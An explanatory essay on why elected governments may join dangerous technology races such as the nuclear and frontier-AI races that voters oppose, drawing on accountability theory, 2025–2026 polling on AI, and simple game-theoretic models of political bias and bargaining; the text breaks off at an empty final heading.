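# Why elected governments may pursue dangerous technology races that their populations oppose

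## How elections are meant to control leaders, and what a technology race is

In a representative democracy, voters choose leaders to govern for them and can keep or replace those leaders at regular elections. This is the main control a population has over its government. In principle, it covers decisions about weapons and dangerous technologies as much as those about taxes and schools.

Some of the most dangerous decisions arise in a technology race, in which states or firms speed up a technology because they fear that a rival will have it first. The nuclear arms race is the standard example, and the race to build the most capable AI models is the current one. Both carry catastrophic risk, which is a chance of harm to a whole society or to humanity, much of it irreversible. If most people in a democracy would rather not run such a risk, it is puzzling that a government they can vote out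 runs it anyway. The rival may leave the government little choice, elections may control leaders less than the theory suggests, or most people may mind the race less than polls imply.

### The chain of delegation

Fearon (1999), in *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, set two conditions for A to be accountable to B. There must be an understanding that A has to act on B's behalf, and B must have some power to reward or punish A for how A does so. Economists call B the principal and A the agent, so voters are principals and leaders are their agents. Democratic accountability is the voters' power to learn what leaders do and to reward or remove them for it.

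In a block of flats, thirty owners might elect a committee, which hires a manager, who hires a roofer. Most of the owners pay for the roof without ever speaking to the roofer. A state delegates in more steps. Strøm, Müller and Bergman (2003) compared the 17 parliamentary democracies of Western Europe and traced four: voters delegate to members of parliament, parliament to a prime minister and cabinet, the cabinet to individual ministers, and ministers to civil servants. In a presidential system such as that of the United States, voters choose the legislature and the president separately. Weapons and advanced technology add another step, because agencies rely on contractors for much of the work.

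Three things can go wrong at any link. The aims may differ, as when the manager wants to avoid trouble while the owners want a sound roof. The roofer may know about rot in the beams and not mention it, which is hidden information. He can also skimp on the work because nobody climbs up to watch him, which is hidden action. Both are information asymmetries, in which the agent knows things about the risk, or about its own conduct, that the principal does not.

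In government, the problem starts with candidates, who know more about their own convictions than any voter can and will want to keep their seats as well as govern. A legislature has to judge a president or prime minister who reads intelligence reports that most members never see. If the executive tells them that a rival is ahead, few of them can check. The executive's aims may also differ from the country's. *Principal-Agent Problems*, a set of teaching notes from Game Theory 101, gives the example that leaders may start wars that suit them and hurt the country. Further down, officials have strong reasons to protect their agency's budget, staff and jurisdiction, according to Econlib's introduction to the economics of politics. The minister above them sees only part of what they do. A contractor knows its own costs and failed tests, and it may gain by overstating the costs and playing down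 the failures.

Firms with government contracts can also give politicians bad incentives. *The Control of Politicians* (Barro, 1973) lists ways these firms can repay politicians who favour them: campaign contributions, business for a politician's law firm, lecture fees, and promises of a later job.

How the chain of delegation is arranged affects which of these problems voters can address. Strøm (2000), in *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies*, thought that parliamentary systems may be particularly good at keeping unsuitable people out of office but are less reliable at correcting misconduct by people already in it. He also listed a lack of transparency as one of their disadvantages.

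### Punishing bad conduct and picking better people

One way elections can control leaders is through the threat of losing office. Barro modelled a country where everyone wants the same amount of public spending, including the politician in charge, who also looks after his own interests. Without that threat, he overspends because he receives part of what the government overpays its suppliers. The prospect of losing the next election brings spending closer to the level people want, but not all the way down to it, even when there are plenty of willing challengers. How close it gets depends on how much he can make on the side, the salary of the office and how often elections are held. Barro deliberately left disagreement among voters out of the model, so a divided public does not cause the remaining gap.

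Ferejohn (1986), in *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, drops Barro's assumption that voters can see what their politicians are doing. The voter in this model sees only how well he has fared, which depends on both the leader's work and luck. Campaign promises are worthless because nobody can make a politician keep them, so the voter sets a standard and re-elects the incumbent if the term turned out well enough. If the standard is too high, the incumbent gives up on re-election and takes what he can while in office, and if it is too low, he can meet it with little effort. Officials can take more for themselves when they have a larger information advantage over voters.

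Ferejohn pointed out two further weaknesses. A politician in his last term does not face another election, though a party that expects to continue after he leaves office may keep him in line. When voters want different things, an incumbent can play one group off against another, unless they agree to judge him by a measure of how the whole country has done.

Owners can also treat the annual vote as a hiring decision. They then choose whichever candidate they expect to look after the building better next year, without considering whether the current manager deserves punishment for last winter. Fearon argued that elections make more sense as a way to select good politicians than to punish poor performance, especially when voters doubt that they can observe what politicians do or judge whether it serves the public. In a technology race, a good politician in this sense would weigh the danger roughly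 as the voters would, even when voters weren't watching.

Selection and punishment can conflict. An owner who thinks only about next year will keep a bad manager if the other applicant looks worse, and a manager who knows this has less to fear. *Replacement and Reputation* (Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei, 2025) models both purposes together, with some politicians who always make an effort and opportunists who make it only when it benefits them. When effort takes little sacrifice, performance is a good guide to effort, and politicians care about the future, the threat of removal can keep even opportunists working from the start. But the same conditions also allow outcomes in which opportunists keep returning to office and shirking. Surprisingly, the long-run result is more certain when the threat is too weak to keep opportunists working constantly. Every opportunist then eventually loses office,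 and a politician who always makes an effort eventually gets in and stays in. In a technology race, however, a bad incumbent may do something irreversible before voters reach that outcome.

Barro and Ferejohn both published in *Public Choice*, the journal of a field with the same name, which studies voters, politicians and officials as people with interests of their own. *Politics Without Romance* (Buchanan, 2003), an account by one of the field's founders, recalled that economists in the middle of the twentieth century compared real, flawed markets to an imagined government that would correct those flaws perfectly. Public choice was meant to end that comparison. Critics object that people behave differently when they choose for the public. Buchanan agreed that people in political roles act to some degree for what they take to be the general interest, but he held that ordinary incentives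 still matter. *Self-Interest and Public Interest* (Munger, 2011) made a similar reply to evidence that politicians and officials are often public-spirited. So a minister can sincerely fear a foreign rival and also know that the new programme will bring jobs to her district. Researchers can study what she would do under different rules, or with different information, without deciding which motive is the real one. They can study voters in the same way, who have little reason to examine a policy when a single vote hardly ever settles it.

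### Congruence and responsiveness

Researchers use two measures of whether governments do what their voters want. Congruence is agreement between a policy and what the majority wants at a given time. Responsiveness is how much policy changes when public preferences change. Louwerse and Andeweg (2020), in *Measuring representation*, described congruence as static and responsiveness as dynamic.

A government can be responsive without being congruent, or congruent without being responsive. Matsusaka (2025), in *“Congruence” and “Responsiveness” in the Study of Representation*, gave the example of a state whose minimum wage is $11 and whose citizens want $10, then change their minds and want $11. A perfectly responsive government would raise the wage to $12 and remain a dollar away from what they want, while a government that did nothing would now match them exactly. Similarly, a government that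 spends twice what voters want on missiles, and trims the budget a little whenever support falls, is responsive but far from congruent.

The difference shows up in real legislatures. Matsusaka studied 4,192 votes by American state legislators on 33 laws that voters later approved or repealed in referendums, which showed what each legislator's district thought of the same law. Each extra percentage point of public support was associated with a 1.08-point higher chance that the legislator had voted yes. By that measure the legislators were very attentive, but only 66 percent of their votes agreed with the district's majority, compared with the 50 percent expected from random voting. When Matsusaka compared the two measures by law and by chamber, he found no visible relation between them.

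Results for whole policies are lower still. Lax and Phillips (2012), in *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, estimated opinion on 39 policies in the American states and found that policy was highly responsive to opinion but matched the majority only half the time. Matsusaka, in *Popular Control of Public Policy*, found that policy matched the majority 59 percent of the time on ten prominent issues.

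These studies cover issues such as plastic bags, same-sex marriage and dove hunting, and their percentages may not carry over to weapons programmes. But they show that policy often conflicts with majority opinion even in ordinary American state politics, where there is no foreign rival and little secrecy. If a government joins a technology race that most of its people oppose, the race itself may have little to do with that conflict.

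### The nuclear race and the AI race

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in 1945 and the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949. Within a few years both had hydrogen bombs, and over the Cold War they built tens of thousands of warheads between them. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes how close they came to using one during the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, when American warships dropped depth charges near a Soviet submarine that was out of radio contact and carried a nuclear torpedo. By its account, the captain and the political officer agreed to fire, and only the presence of a more senior officer, Vasili Arkhipov, prevented it. Governments make the decisions in a nuclear arms race. A president or prime minister and a small circle of advisers decide what to build, and in a democracy the legislature approves the money.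 Military services and government agencies run the programmes, and laboratories and private contractors do the work with the state as their customer. In a democracy, voters therefore delegate these decisions to the people they elect, whereas Soviet citizens had no competitive election in which to object.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. As of October 2026, a small number of private firms build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. The firms compete for customers and investors, and many officials in Washington and Beijing also see a race between the two countries. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the danger as competitive pressure to deploy AI in unsafe ways, even though this is in nobody's interest. They expect this pressure to push armed forces towards autonomous weapons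 and companies towards putting profit before safety. The firms decide what to train and when to release it, and voters can neither appoint nor dismiss their executives. Governments can leave the firms alone, buy their products, fund research and data centres, limit exports of advanced chips, or pass safety laws.

Voters can more easily blame a president for ordering a new bomb than for letting a company train a more dangerous model. In the second case he has mostly failed to act, and he can blame the company, the legislature or China.

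### When a gap between policy and opinion is a failure

If polls show that a majority opposes a technology race and the government pursues it anyway, accountability may have failed, but the polls alone don't establish that.

Voters must actually hold the opinion attributed to them. Matsusaka notes that small changes in wording can change poll results a lot. Partly for this reason, he preferred referendums, where people vote after hearing a campaign and the result becomes law. If a majority disappears when the question mentions a foreign rival, it is poor evidence of what voters want.

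It must also be true that a faithful government would have acted differently. There is an old argument that good representatives sometimes defy their voters. Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century British politician, held that a representative should work for the nation's interest and need not follow specific instructions, as Häfner summarises him. Scudder and Grillos reject both complete indifference to public opinion and perfect agreement with it as benchmarks for fair representation. Indifference is the wrong comparison because representatives and citizens already want some of the same things, so they would sometimes agree anyway. Perfect agreement is also wrong, because it may be impossible and because a majority can tyrannise a minority.

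In the block of flats, the test is whether the manager did what someone who shared the owners' aims and knew everything she knows would have done. Suppose the owners vote against a new roof and she orders one anyway. If she has found rot that they don't know about, and they would have ordered the roof themselves had they seen it, she has served them well, though she ought to tell them. She has not served them well if she ordered it to give her brother the work. The owners can't tell which of these happened from seeing the scaffolding go up.

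Voters who dislike a technology race may dislike losing it even more, so a government that joins because the rival will certainly go ahead may be acting as they would. A government fails its voters if it joins because ministers expect glory or contractors expect orders, or if it could have had an agreement to slow down but never tried for one. Majority support for a race also needs scrutiny, since voters may support it only because their leaders have overstated the rival's progress.

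## What populations want, and how firmly they want it

Most Americans worry about AI, and most also think the United States must develop it faster than China. Whether they oppose the race depends on which of these views one counts as their preference. People who want rules for AI may not want less of it, and people who want slower development may still oppose a ban.

### Worry, regulation, slowing down and prohibition

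Different pollsters have measured these attitudes in the United States. Pew Research Center (2026) regularly asks whether the increased use of AI worries or excites people. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) uses forced choices to test attitudes to regulation directly. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll on slowing AI down. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey for the Future of Life Institute, covers prohibition. The institute wants a ban on superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds people at almost all economically useful work) until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

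| Attitude | What the pollster asked | Survey | Answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worry | Does the increased use of AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | Pew Research Center, 22–28 June 2026, 3,488 adults | 52% more concerned, 9% more excited, 37% equally both |
| Regulation | Mandatory safety and security standards for the most advanced AI, or no regulation? | AI Policy Institute, June 2026, voters | 78% standards, 14% no regulation |
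| Slowing down | Would it be good or bad to slow AI development? | Reuters/Ipsos in The Straits Times, to 20 September 2026, 1,277 adults | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Prohibition | Should anyone develop superintelligence before it is demonstrably safe and controllable? | Bryson Gillette, 29 September–5 October 2025, 2,000 adults | 64% no |

Pew's question covers many worries besides fear of a catastrophe. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 71 percent of Americans expect AI to make their personal information less secure, and Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that seven in ten expect it to cut jobs. Fear of losing control of the technology is also widespread. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), published by the polling centre AP-NORC, reported that eight in ten adults want the government to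 make human control of AI a priority, and as many want it to protect workers. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes a Minnesota truck driver whose main concern is that self-driving trucks will take his job. He could give Pew the same answer as someone who fears human extinction but want something quite different from the government.

The large majority for regulation should be discounted somewhat. The AI Policy Institute advocates AI rules and wrote the options it put to voters. Mandatory standards won every pairing in which they appeared, but "no regulation" is an easy option to beat. People can also want rules and expect little from them. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67 percent of adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62 percent in 2024.

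Many polls ask about the pace of AI, but the answers don't show what people want done about it. In the February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults by Gottfried and colleagues, 63 percent thought AI was advancing too quickly, 2 percent too slowly and 19 percent at about the right pace, while 16 percent weren't sure. In AP-NORC's September poll, reported in the Los Angeles Times, 64 percent said too fast, 8 percent too slow and 27 percent about right, which leaves almost nobody undecided. The "too fast" shares are nearly the same, but AP-NORC's other two are larger. If AP-NORC didn't offer "not sure" as an answer, people without a view may have mostly chosen "about right". When YouGov (2026) asked a similar question in May, 71 percent said too fast.

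When Reuters/Ipsos asked specifically about slowing down AI, agreement was lower, at 55 percent. Few people opposed it, but nearly a third took no side. Large AI companies were calling for a slowdown at the time, and 69 percent of respondents had followed the news about this.

The 64 percent who support prohibition want superintelligence held back only until developers can show that it is safe. That is a much weaker demand than stopping AI completely, which very few Americans wanted in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll as corroborating the 64 percent. But in that poll, from 2023, 61 percent agreed that AI threatens humanity's future, which shows worry rather than support for prohibition. The evidence that people support prohibition is therefore much thinner than the evidence that they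 support rules, and it relies on a survey that a campaigning organisation paid for.

### When a rival carries on

Donald Trump has argued against slowing AI down because China would gain an advantage. Much of the public shares his concern about China. In the CBS News/YouGov poll of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September 2026, most thought the United States needs AI to be competitive and must develop it faster than China. Yet the same sample preferred slowing AI down over stopping it or pressing on. These answers are consistent only if China slows down as well, or if Americans think their country can safely lose some of its lead.

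When polls make Americans choose between AI safety and staying ahead of other countries, most choose safety. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 percent said it was more important for the country to develop AI safely and responsibly, while 23 percent said it was more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports on a February survey of 1,741 registered voters that posed the trade-off more sharply. Respondents consistently chose rules, even at the risk of losing the American lead. AP-NORC asked people to rate each priority separately. About eight in ten called human control of AI extremely or very important, and slightly under half said the same of competing with China.

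The wording explains some of this. Hardly anyone wants AI developed irresponsibly, and a respondent can choose safety without believing that the country will lose its lead as a result. "The rest of the world" is also a vaguer opponent than a Chinese government with a better model. Change Research did name China, but it asked about rules, and a voter can accept safety rules that slow development a little without accepting a halt.

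Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with America's technological position, surveyed Americans in 2025. Respondents wanted their country to advance in AI, but they also wanted safety rules, independent testing and cooperation with other countries. Only 19 percent of Republicans wanted the United States to work on its own. The alternative in that question was working with allies, so the answers are weak evidence of how Americans would view a bargain with China.

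A pollster could measure how much a rival affects opinion by asking a random half of a sample about slowing down, and the other half about slowing down while China continues. Michael Horowitz ran a similar experiment on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), he found that Americans became significantly more willing to develop such weapons when they learned that other countries or armed groups might do so.

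For AI in general, comparing existing poll questions gives only a rough idea of how mentioning competition affects answers. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, slowing down led by 42 points when the question mentioned no competitor, and safety led by 50 points when the alternative was staying ahead of the world. The cautious answer clearly kept a large lead when competition was mentioned, although the two questions are too different for the eight-point gap to mean much. But CBS found a majority for developing AI faster than China, so politicians on either side can quote a majority from the same week of September 2026.

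### Countries where the public is less worried

Pew Research Center (2023), in a summary it has since updated, reported less concern about AI in many of 24 other countries than in the United States. Governments in those countries may therefore face less public opposition if they race to develop it.

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) tested what people would want from a law on AI, which a comparison of feelings doesn't show. In December 2025, they showed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI and asked them to pick one from each pair. The proposals differed in whether they aimed at innovation or safety, whether governments or firms were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Because these combinations varied from pair to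 pair, they could estimate how much each feature added to a proposal's appeal.

Proposals aimed at safety were 12 percentage points more likely to win than those aimed at innovation, or roughly 56 percent against 44. That difference was about four times as large as the one made by either of the other features. Pairs in which both proposals had the same aim pull each score towards 50, so the gap would probably be wider if safety proposals faced only innovation proposals. Even so, the preference is milder than the 73 to 23 in the Reuters/Ipsos poll. People give safety less weight when it is one of several features of a law than when a pollster asks about it alone.

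The preference was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, modest in India, and too small to distinguish from chance in China. Yet Chinese respondents were among the most supportive of regulating AI in general, so people can want the state to regulate a technology and still want it to advance quickly. An Indian government that pressed ahead with AI would face much less public disagreement than an American one. The Chinese result may be less reliable, since people in an authoritarian state may guard their answers.

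Respondents in five of the seven countries preferred international rules to national ones, but Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. Public pressure for a treaty is therefore weakest in the United States and China, the two racing countries that would have to sign it. Across the whole sample, people with high education, high income and managerial or professional jobs cared less about putting safety first than other respondents did. Politicians and senior officials mostly come from that group, so their views could differ somewhat from their voters' even without lobbying or a foreign threat.

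### Military AI and autonomous weapons

In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) found conditional acceptance of military uses of AI, which might be expected to meet the most resistance. This held in all nine countries they studied: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. In January 2026 they asked 1,000 people in each country to rate six uses from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to find enemy supply routes to a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units with no human involved.

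People rated uses that could kill lower than uses that could not, and among the lethal ones they liked a system less the more it decided for itself. The autonomous defence system came last in every country. Its average still fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. (The study gives the midpoint as 3.5, but on a scale from 1 to 7 it is 4, and the British figure is below the middle only by that measure.)

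Earlier polls found far more opposition. In a 28-country survey that Ipsos conducted in late 2020 for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 62 percent opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons. Five years of war and AI progress may have changed some minds, but the questions also differed. A weapon that picks its own human targets sounds worse than a defence system that destroys enemy units, and a seven-point scale lets doubtful respondents choose an answer between yes and no. Anyone who quotes only one of these results will misjudge how much public opinion constrains a government.

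Jungherr and colleagues also found that the best predictor of support for military AI was a belief that AI benefits society. Each extra point on that scale was associated with a 0.45-point higher rating of military AI. The corresponding figure for a hawkish outlook, meaning readiness to accept military force, was 0.17. Moral objections to machines making life-and-death decisions predicted lower ratings for the autonomous defence system but were almost unrelated to views on the six uses taken together.

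Unexpectedly, people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more favourable to its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some respondents fear AI because it is powerful, and for the same reason think their own forces need it if other states have it. A single survey can't confirm this, and people who rate the risks highly may simply be those who think AI matters. But if the suggestion is right, growing alarm about AI could increase support for an arms race.

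Distrust of a particular rival made only a small difference to support for military AI. In Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, support rose by about 0.05 points on a seven-point scale for each point of distrust of Russia, so people with no trust in Russia would be only about 0.3 points more supportive than people with complete trust. However, these figures compare people who already held these views, and a government that announced a Russian breakthrough might get a stronger reaction.

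### How firm are these opinions?

Some people who answer a poll have no opinion until the pollster asks for one. Philip Converse, an American political scientist, concluded this in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) from interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many of them changed sides from one interview to the next on whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business. Their answers in 1956 and 1960 were about as closely related as answers given two years apart. If people had been changing their minds gradually, the longer gap should have shown more change. The pattern suggested that a minority held fixed views and the others answered more or less at random. Converse later called such answers non-attitudes. Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that vague questions could produce much of the same instability among people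 with real opinions.

Steady polling averages do not rule out non-attitudes. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 50 percent in June 2025 to 52 percent a year later, a change close to the margin of error. Many people could have switched sides between the two surveys as long as the switches cancelled out. Other measures have been less steady. Gallup (2026), in a survey with Bentley University, reported that Americans became less favourable towards AI after two years of improving attitudes, with the largest shift among young adults.

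John Zaller offered a less bleak account in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He argued that most people hold considerations that point in different directions. A worker might like what a chatbot does for her, fear for her job, and have heard that China is catching up. When an interviewer calls, she answers from whichever of these comes to mind first, which depends partly on the wording of the question and on recent news. On this account, the cautious majority for safety and the majority for outpacing China can both be sincere, and neither is the public's single true view.

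Zaller also explained that people pick up considerations from politicians, experts and journalists, and that those who follow politics tend to accept the ones from their own side. Attentive voters of both parties therefore move together when their leaders agree and split along party lines when their leaders disagree.

By early 2026, AI had not divided Americans much along party lines. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) in February and March, 45 percent of Democrats and 38 percent of Republicans took a negative view of it. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the center, found the low level of polarisation striking. Around the end of May, 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans told YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's September survey, the share was still about three-quarters among Democrats but only about half among Republicans.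 The two pollsters asked different questions, so their results can't establish that Republicans followed Trump. But Zaller's account predicts this pattern when a party's leader comes out against slowing down, and if it continues, the cross-party majority may not last.

A deliberative poll is one way to find out what people would think if they had more information. Organisers survey a random sample, give participants balanced briefings and time to discuss them with each other and with experts, and then survey them again. Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran one in 2023 on how AI chatbots should behave, with participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Because of that focus, the results are a poor guide to what participants would have concluded about a race between states.

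It is also unclear which way more information would shift public opinion. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who knew more about AI supported regulation more strongly, but the better-educated and better-paid professionals in their study were less inclined to put safety before innovation.

### Arguments against the nuclear ban treaty

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is a better test of how firmly people hold their views, because governments have campaigned against it even though many of their citizens like it. The treaty, adopted at the United Nations in 2017, forbids its members to develop, possess or use nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed state has joined it, and neither has Japan, which relies on American nuclear protection. In *Japanese Public Opinion, Political Persuasion, and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2020), Jonathon Baron, Rebecca Davis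 Gibbons and Stephen Herzog found that about 75 percent of 1,333 Japanese respondents supported the treaty and about 18 percent opposed it.

In *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (2022), the same three researchers tested how well such support withstands official criticism. Americans who were shown the kinds of argument their government makes against the treaty supported it less than those who were shown none.

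Respondents may have first answered without considering the drawbacks, then changed their minds when they heard a good objection. In that case, the early polls overstated how much the public wanted the treaty, and the government's refusal looks less like a failure to represent it. Or respondents may have deferred to officials whose claims they could not check. A government that can lower support for a policy by criticising it can later cite the lower support to justify its position. Survey experiments also measure reactions within minutes, so they don't show whether those reactions would last through a public campaign in which both sides made their case.

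The proposed AI slowdown has not yet had a test of this kind. Its supporters had an unusual advantage in September 2026 because the companies that build frontier AI were also asking for it.

### When the public is less cautious than its leaders

Populations may also want to take more risk than their governments do. Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino found reason to worry about this in *Atomic Aversion* (2013). They asked Americans whether the United States should use a conventional or a nuclear strike to destroy a hypothetical al-Qaeda laboratory in Syria that was building a nuclear weapon. About one in five preferred the nuclear strike when both were equally likely to succeed, but about half did when the conventional strike was only half as likely to succeed as the nuclear one.

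Sagan and Valentino went further in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017). Their respondents read about a war with Iran in which the United States could either fight on, with 20,000 American soldiers expected to die, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to shock the government into surrender. About 56 percent preferred the bomb when it was expected to kill 100,000 civilians. About 48 percent still preferred it when the expected death toll was two million, and nearly six in ten said they would approve if the president ordered it.

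Respondents in such experiments risk nothing, and the scenarios leave out the opposition a real president would face from allies, generals and the press. If the lack of risk is a reason to give these answers less weight, it applies equally to polls in which people say AI should slow down. When restraint would have meant more deaths among their own soldiers, respondents who might dislike nuclear weapons in general were ready to use one. Support for slowing AI could weaken in a similar way during a crisis with China, and a leader who then kept to an agreement might be defying public opinion.

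### How far the polls support the premise

Several pollsters, with different questions and sponsors, have found that far more Americans are worried about AI than enthusiastic about it, and that most want binding safety rules. These are the safest claims about US opinion. A majority also thinks AI is moving too fast, and probably a smaller majority wants it slowed down, provided the question mentions no downside. It is much less certain that most would accept a slowdown while China carried on. When pollsters make them choose, Americans choose safety, but they also want the United States to stay ahead.

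An American government that lets firms race with few binding rules is therefore acting against its voters' wishes, and the polling evidence is strongest on this point. Most voters might support a government that raced under strict rules. The polls provide the least evidence about support for an agreement that would slow both countries, because most of the questions are about what the United States should do and take China's behaviour as given.

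## Rivalry between states and the private stakes of leaders

If a government races because its rival leaves it no better choice, the country needs an agreement with that rival. If it races because its leaders gain more than the country does, the country needs better control of its leaders. A small game with invented numbers separates the two cases.

### A race between two states

In a simple model, two states each choose whether to race or hold back. A lead is worth 10 to a state's population, a deficit is worth −10, and being level is worth 0. Racing therefore improves a state's position by 10 whatever its rival does, because it either creates a lead or closes a deficit. Each state that races also adds a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe in which each population loses C.

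A government is faithful if it weighs gains and losses exactly as its population would. A faithful government gains 10 by racing and adds 0.1C to the expected losses, so it races if C is below 100.

Political bias is a leader's share of the gains from a risky policy divided by the leader's share of its costs. A bias of 1 means the leader's stakes match the country's. A leader with a bias of B counts the gain of 10 as 10B and races if C is below 100B.

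| Who races | Population, C = 40 | Population, C = 150 | Leader with a bias of 2, C = 150 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither country | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only this country | 6 | −5 | 5 |
| Only the rival | −14 | −25 | −35 |
| Both countries | −8 | −30 | −30 |

At C = 40, two faithful governments both race and leave each population at −8, although mutual restraint would have given it 0. A government that stopped alone would leave its people at −14. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The race happens even though both governments are fully accountable, so electing equally faithful replacements would not prevent it. Voters need an agreement under which each state can check that the other is holding back, because a state that broke a bare promise and raced alone would get 6.

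At C = 150, a faithful government restrains itself even if the rival races. A leader with a bias of 2 still races, against his population's interest, because his limit is 200. If both countries have such leaders, each population's result is −30. Better control of leaders is a suitable remedy here, and one country can start alone. If it replaces its leader with a faithful one, its own population's result improves from −30 to −25. The rival's population gains far more, improving to −5.

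Verified restraint would help here too, because two leaders with a bias of 2 still prefer 0 to −30 and would sign an agreement they could trust. That changes if a leader benefits from the programme itself, through prestige or orders for friendly firms, because the agreement would take those benefits away.

It is hard to tell from a race alone which case applies, because nobody knows the real value of C. A leader's bias of 2 changes the outcome only if C is between 100 and 200. Even faithful governments race if C is lower, and even leaders with that bias hold back if it is higher.

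### How bias can prevent a bargain

The idea of political bias comes from a 2007 model of war in Jackson and Morelli's *Political Bias and War*. In the model, two countries both know their chances of winning. A war destroys part of each country's wealth, and the winner takes part of the loser's. Each country has one pivotal decision-maker, who might be a monarch, a president or the median voter.

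A leader's bias is above 1 if he keeps a disproportionate share of the spoils, gains power or personal recognition, has ties to companies that profit, or expects a war to help him win re-election. It can fall below 1 for a democratic leader who would lose office after a defeat, because he may give the costs of war more weight than the country does.

Write p for the chance of winning, G for the share of the loser's wealth that the winner takes, and c for the share of its wealth that each country loses by fighting at all. A leader wants war if

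B × p × G × (rival's wealth) > [c + (1 − p) × G] × (own wealth).

The left side is the expected spoils multiplied by the bias, and the right side is the expected loss. Suppose each country has a wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning, with c at 0.1 and G at 0.4. The expected spoils are 20 and the expected loss is 30, so a leader wants war only if his bias is above 1.5.

Jackson and Morelli then let one country give the other money, territory or some other concession in exchange for peace. If neither leader is biased, and the country that receives the concession can commit to peace, the two countries never fight. War destroys wealth, so some concession always leaves both better off than fighting would. Jackson and Morelli call this "unbiased peace" and offer it as a reason why democracies rarely fight each other, assuming that democratic leaders tend to be less biased. Two democracies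 could still go to war if their leaders were biased enough.

The commitment matters because a payment can make its recipient stronger. In one of their examples, a payment of 10 raises the recipient's chance of winning from one-half to three-quarters, and the recipient still attacks. A payment of 8 barely changes the odds and keeps the peace. In a technology race, a state that offers its rival advanced chips in return for restraint runs the same risk.

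The model is about war, so it applies to races only by analogy. But it supports the reading that faithful governments should be able to bargain their way out of the race at C = 40, provided they can rely on the bargain.

### Why voters might choose a biased leader

Voters may want a leader who is keener to fight than they are. Jackson and Morelli asked which leader a citizen would choose if the citizen had a bias of 1, meaning that their share of a war's gains equals their share of its costs. If countries can't pay each other to avoid war, the citizen always chooses a leader with the same bias. If countries can, the citizen may prefer a more aggressive leader.

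In the same example, each country can choose a leader with a bias of either 1 (unbiased) or 3. If both choose 1, they live in peace and neither pays the other. If only one chooses 3, the other avoids war by paying it 10, which is what a war would cost on average. If both choose 3, no payment can satisfy both leaders and the countries go to war. A country therefore does better with a biased leader when its rival's leader is unbiased. In every equilibrium that avoids war, at least one country has a leader with a bias above 1.

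This strategy can go wrong because countries choose their leaders before they know what will be at stake. If the winner's share turns out to be 0.6 instead of 0.4, the rival can buy off a leader with a bias of 2 but not one with a bias of 3. Jackson and Morelli show that a country may still choose a leader with a bias of 3 if it thinks a share of 0.4 is likely enough, and so occasionally end up at war.

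The race game gives a similar result at C = 150 if the states can make binding deals. A leader with a bias of 2 values racing alone at 5. A concession worth 2.5 to his country is worth 5 to him, which is enough to stop him from racing. His faithful rival has reason to offer it, because the rival would lose 25 if the biased leader raced. The biased leader's population ends up 2.5 better off than it would with a faithful leader. If both populations choose biased leaders to win such concessions, both leaders may race.

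Voters may have chosen a hawkish president because they wanted a tough negotiator, so his hawkishness doesn't prove that elections have failed. This defence of elections is much weaker if he wins no concessions and pursues the race anyway.

Voters can also influence a leader's bargaining position by how they reward him after a crisis. In *The accountability of politicians in international crises*, Ashworth and Ramsay (2022) modelled a leader who values the gains from a crisis as much as citizens do but may bear less of the cost of war. In their model, voters always do best if a leader who starts a crisis and then backs down is less likely to keep office than one who never starts one.

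Whether voters should reward a leader more for backing down or for fighting depends on how destructive the war would be. If it would do fairly little damage, they should reward backing down more, which makes the leader take all of that damage into account. If it would be very destructive, they should reward fighting more. A foreign government that knows the leader will be punished at home for backing down offers better terms, and in the model this prevents war entirely, which is what the voters want. But if the foreign government misjudges how far it can push, the voters have given their leader a reason to fight when war would be most destructive.

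### Leaders with little left to lose

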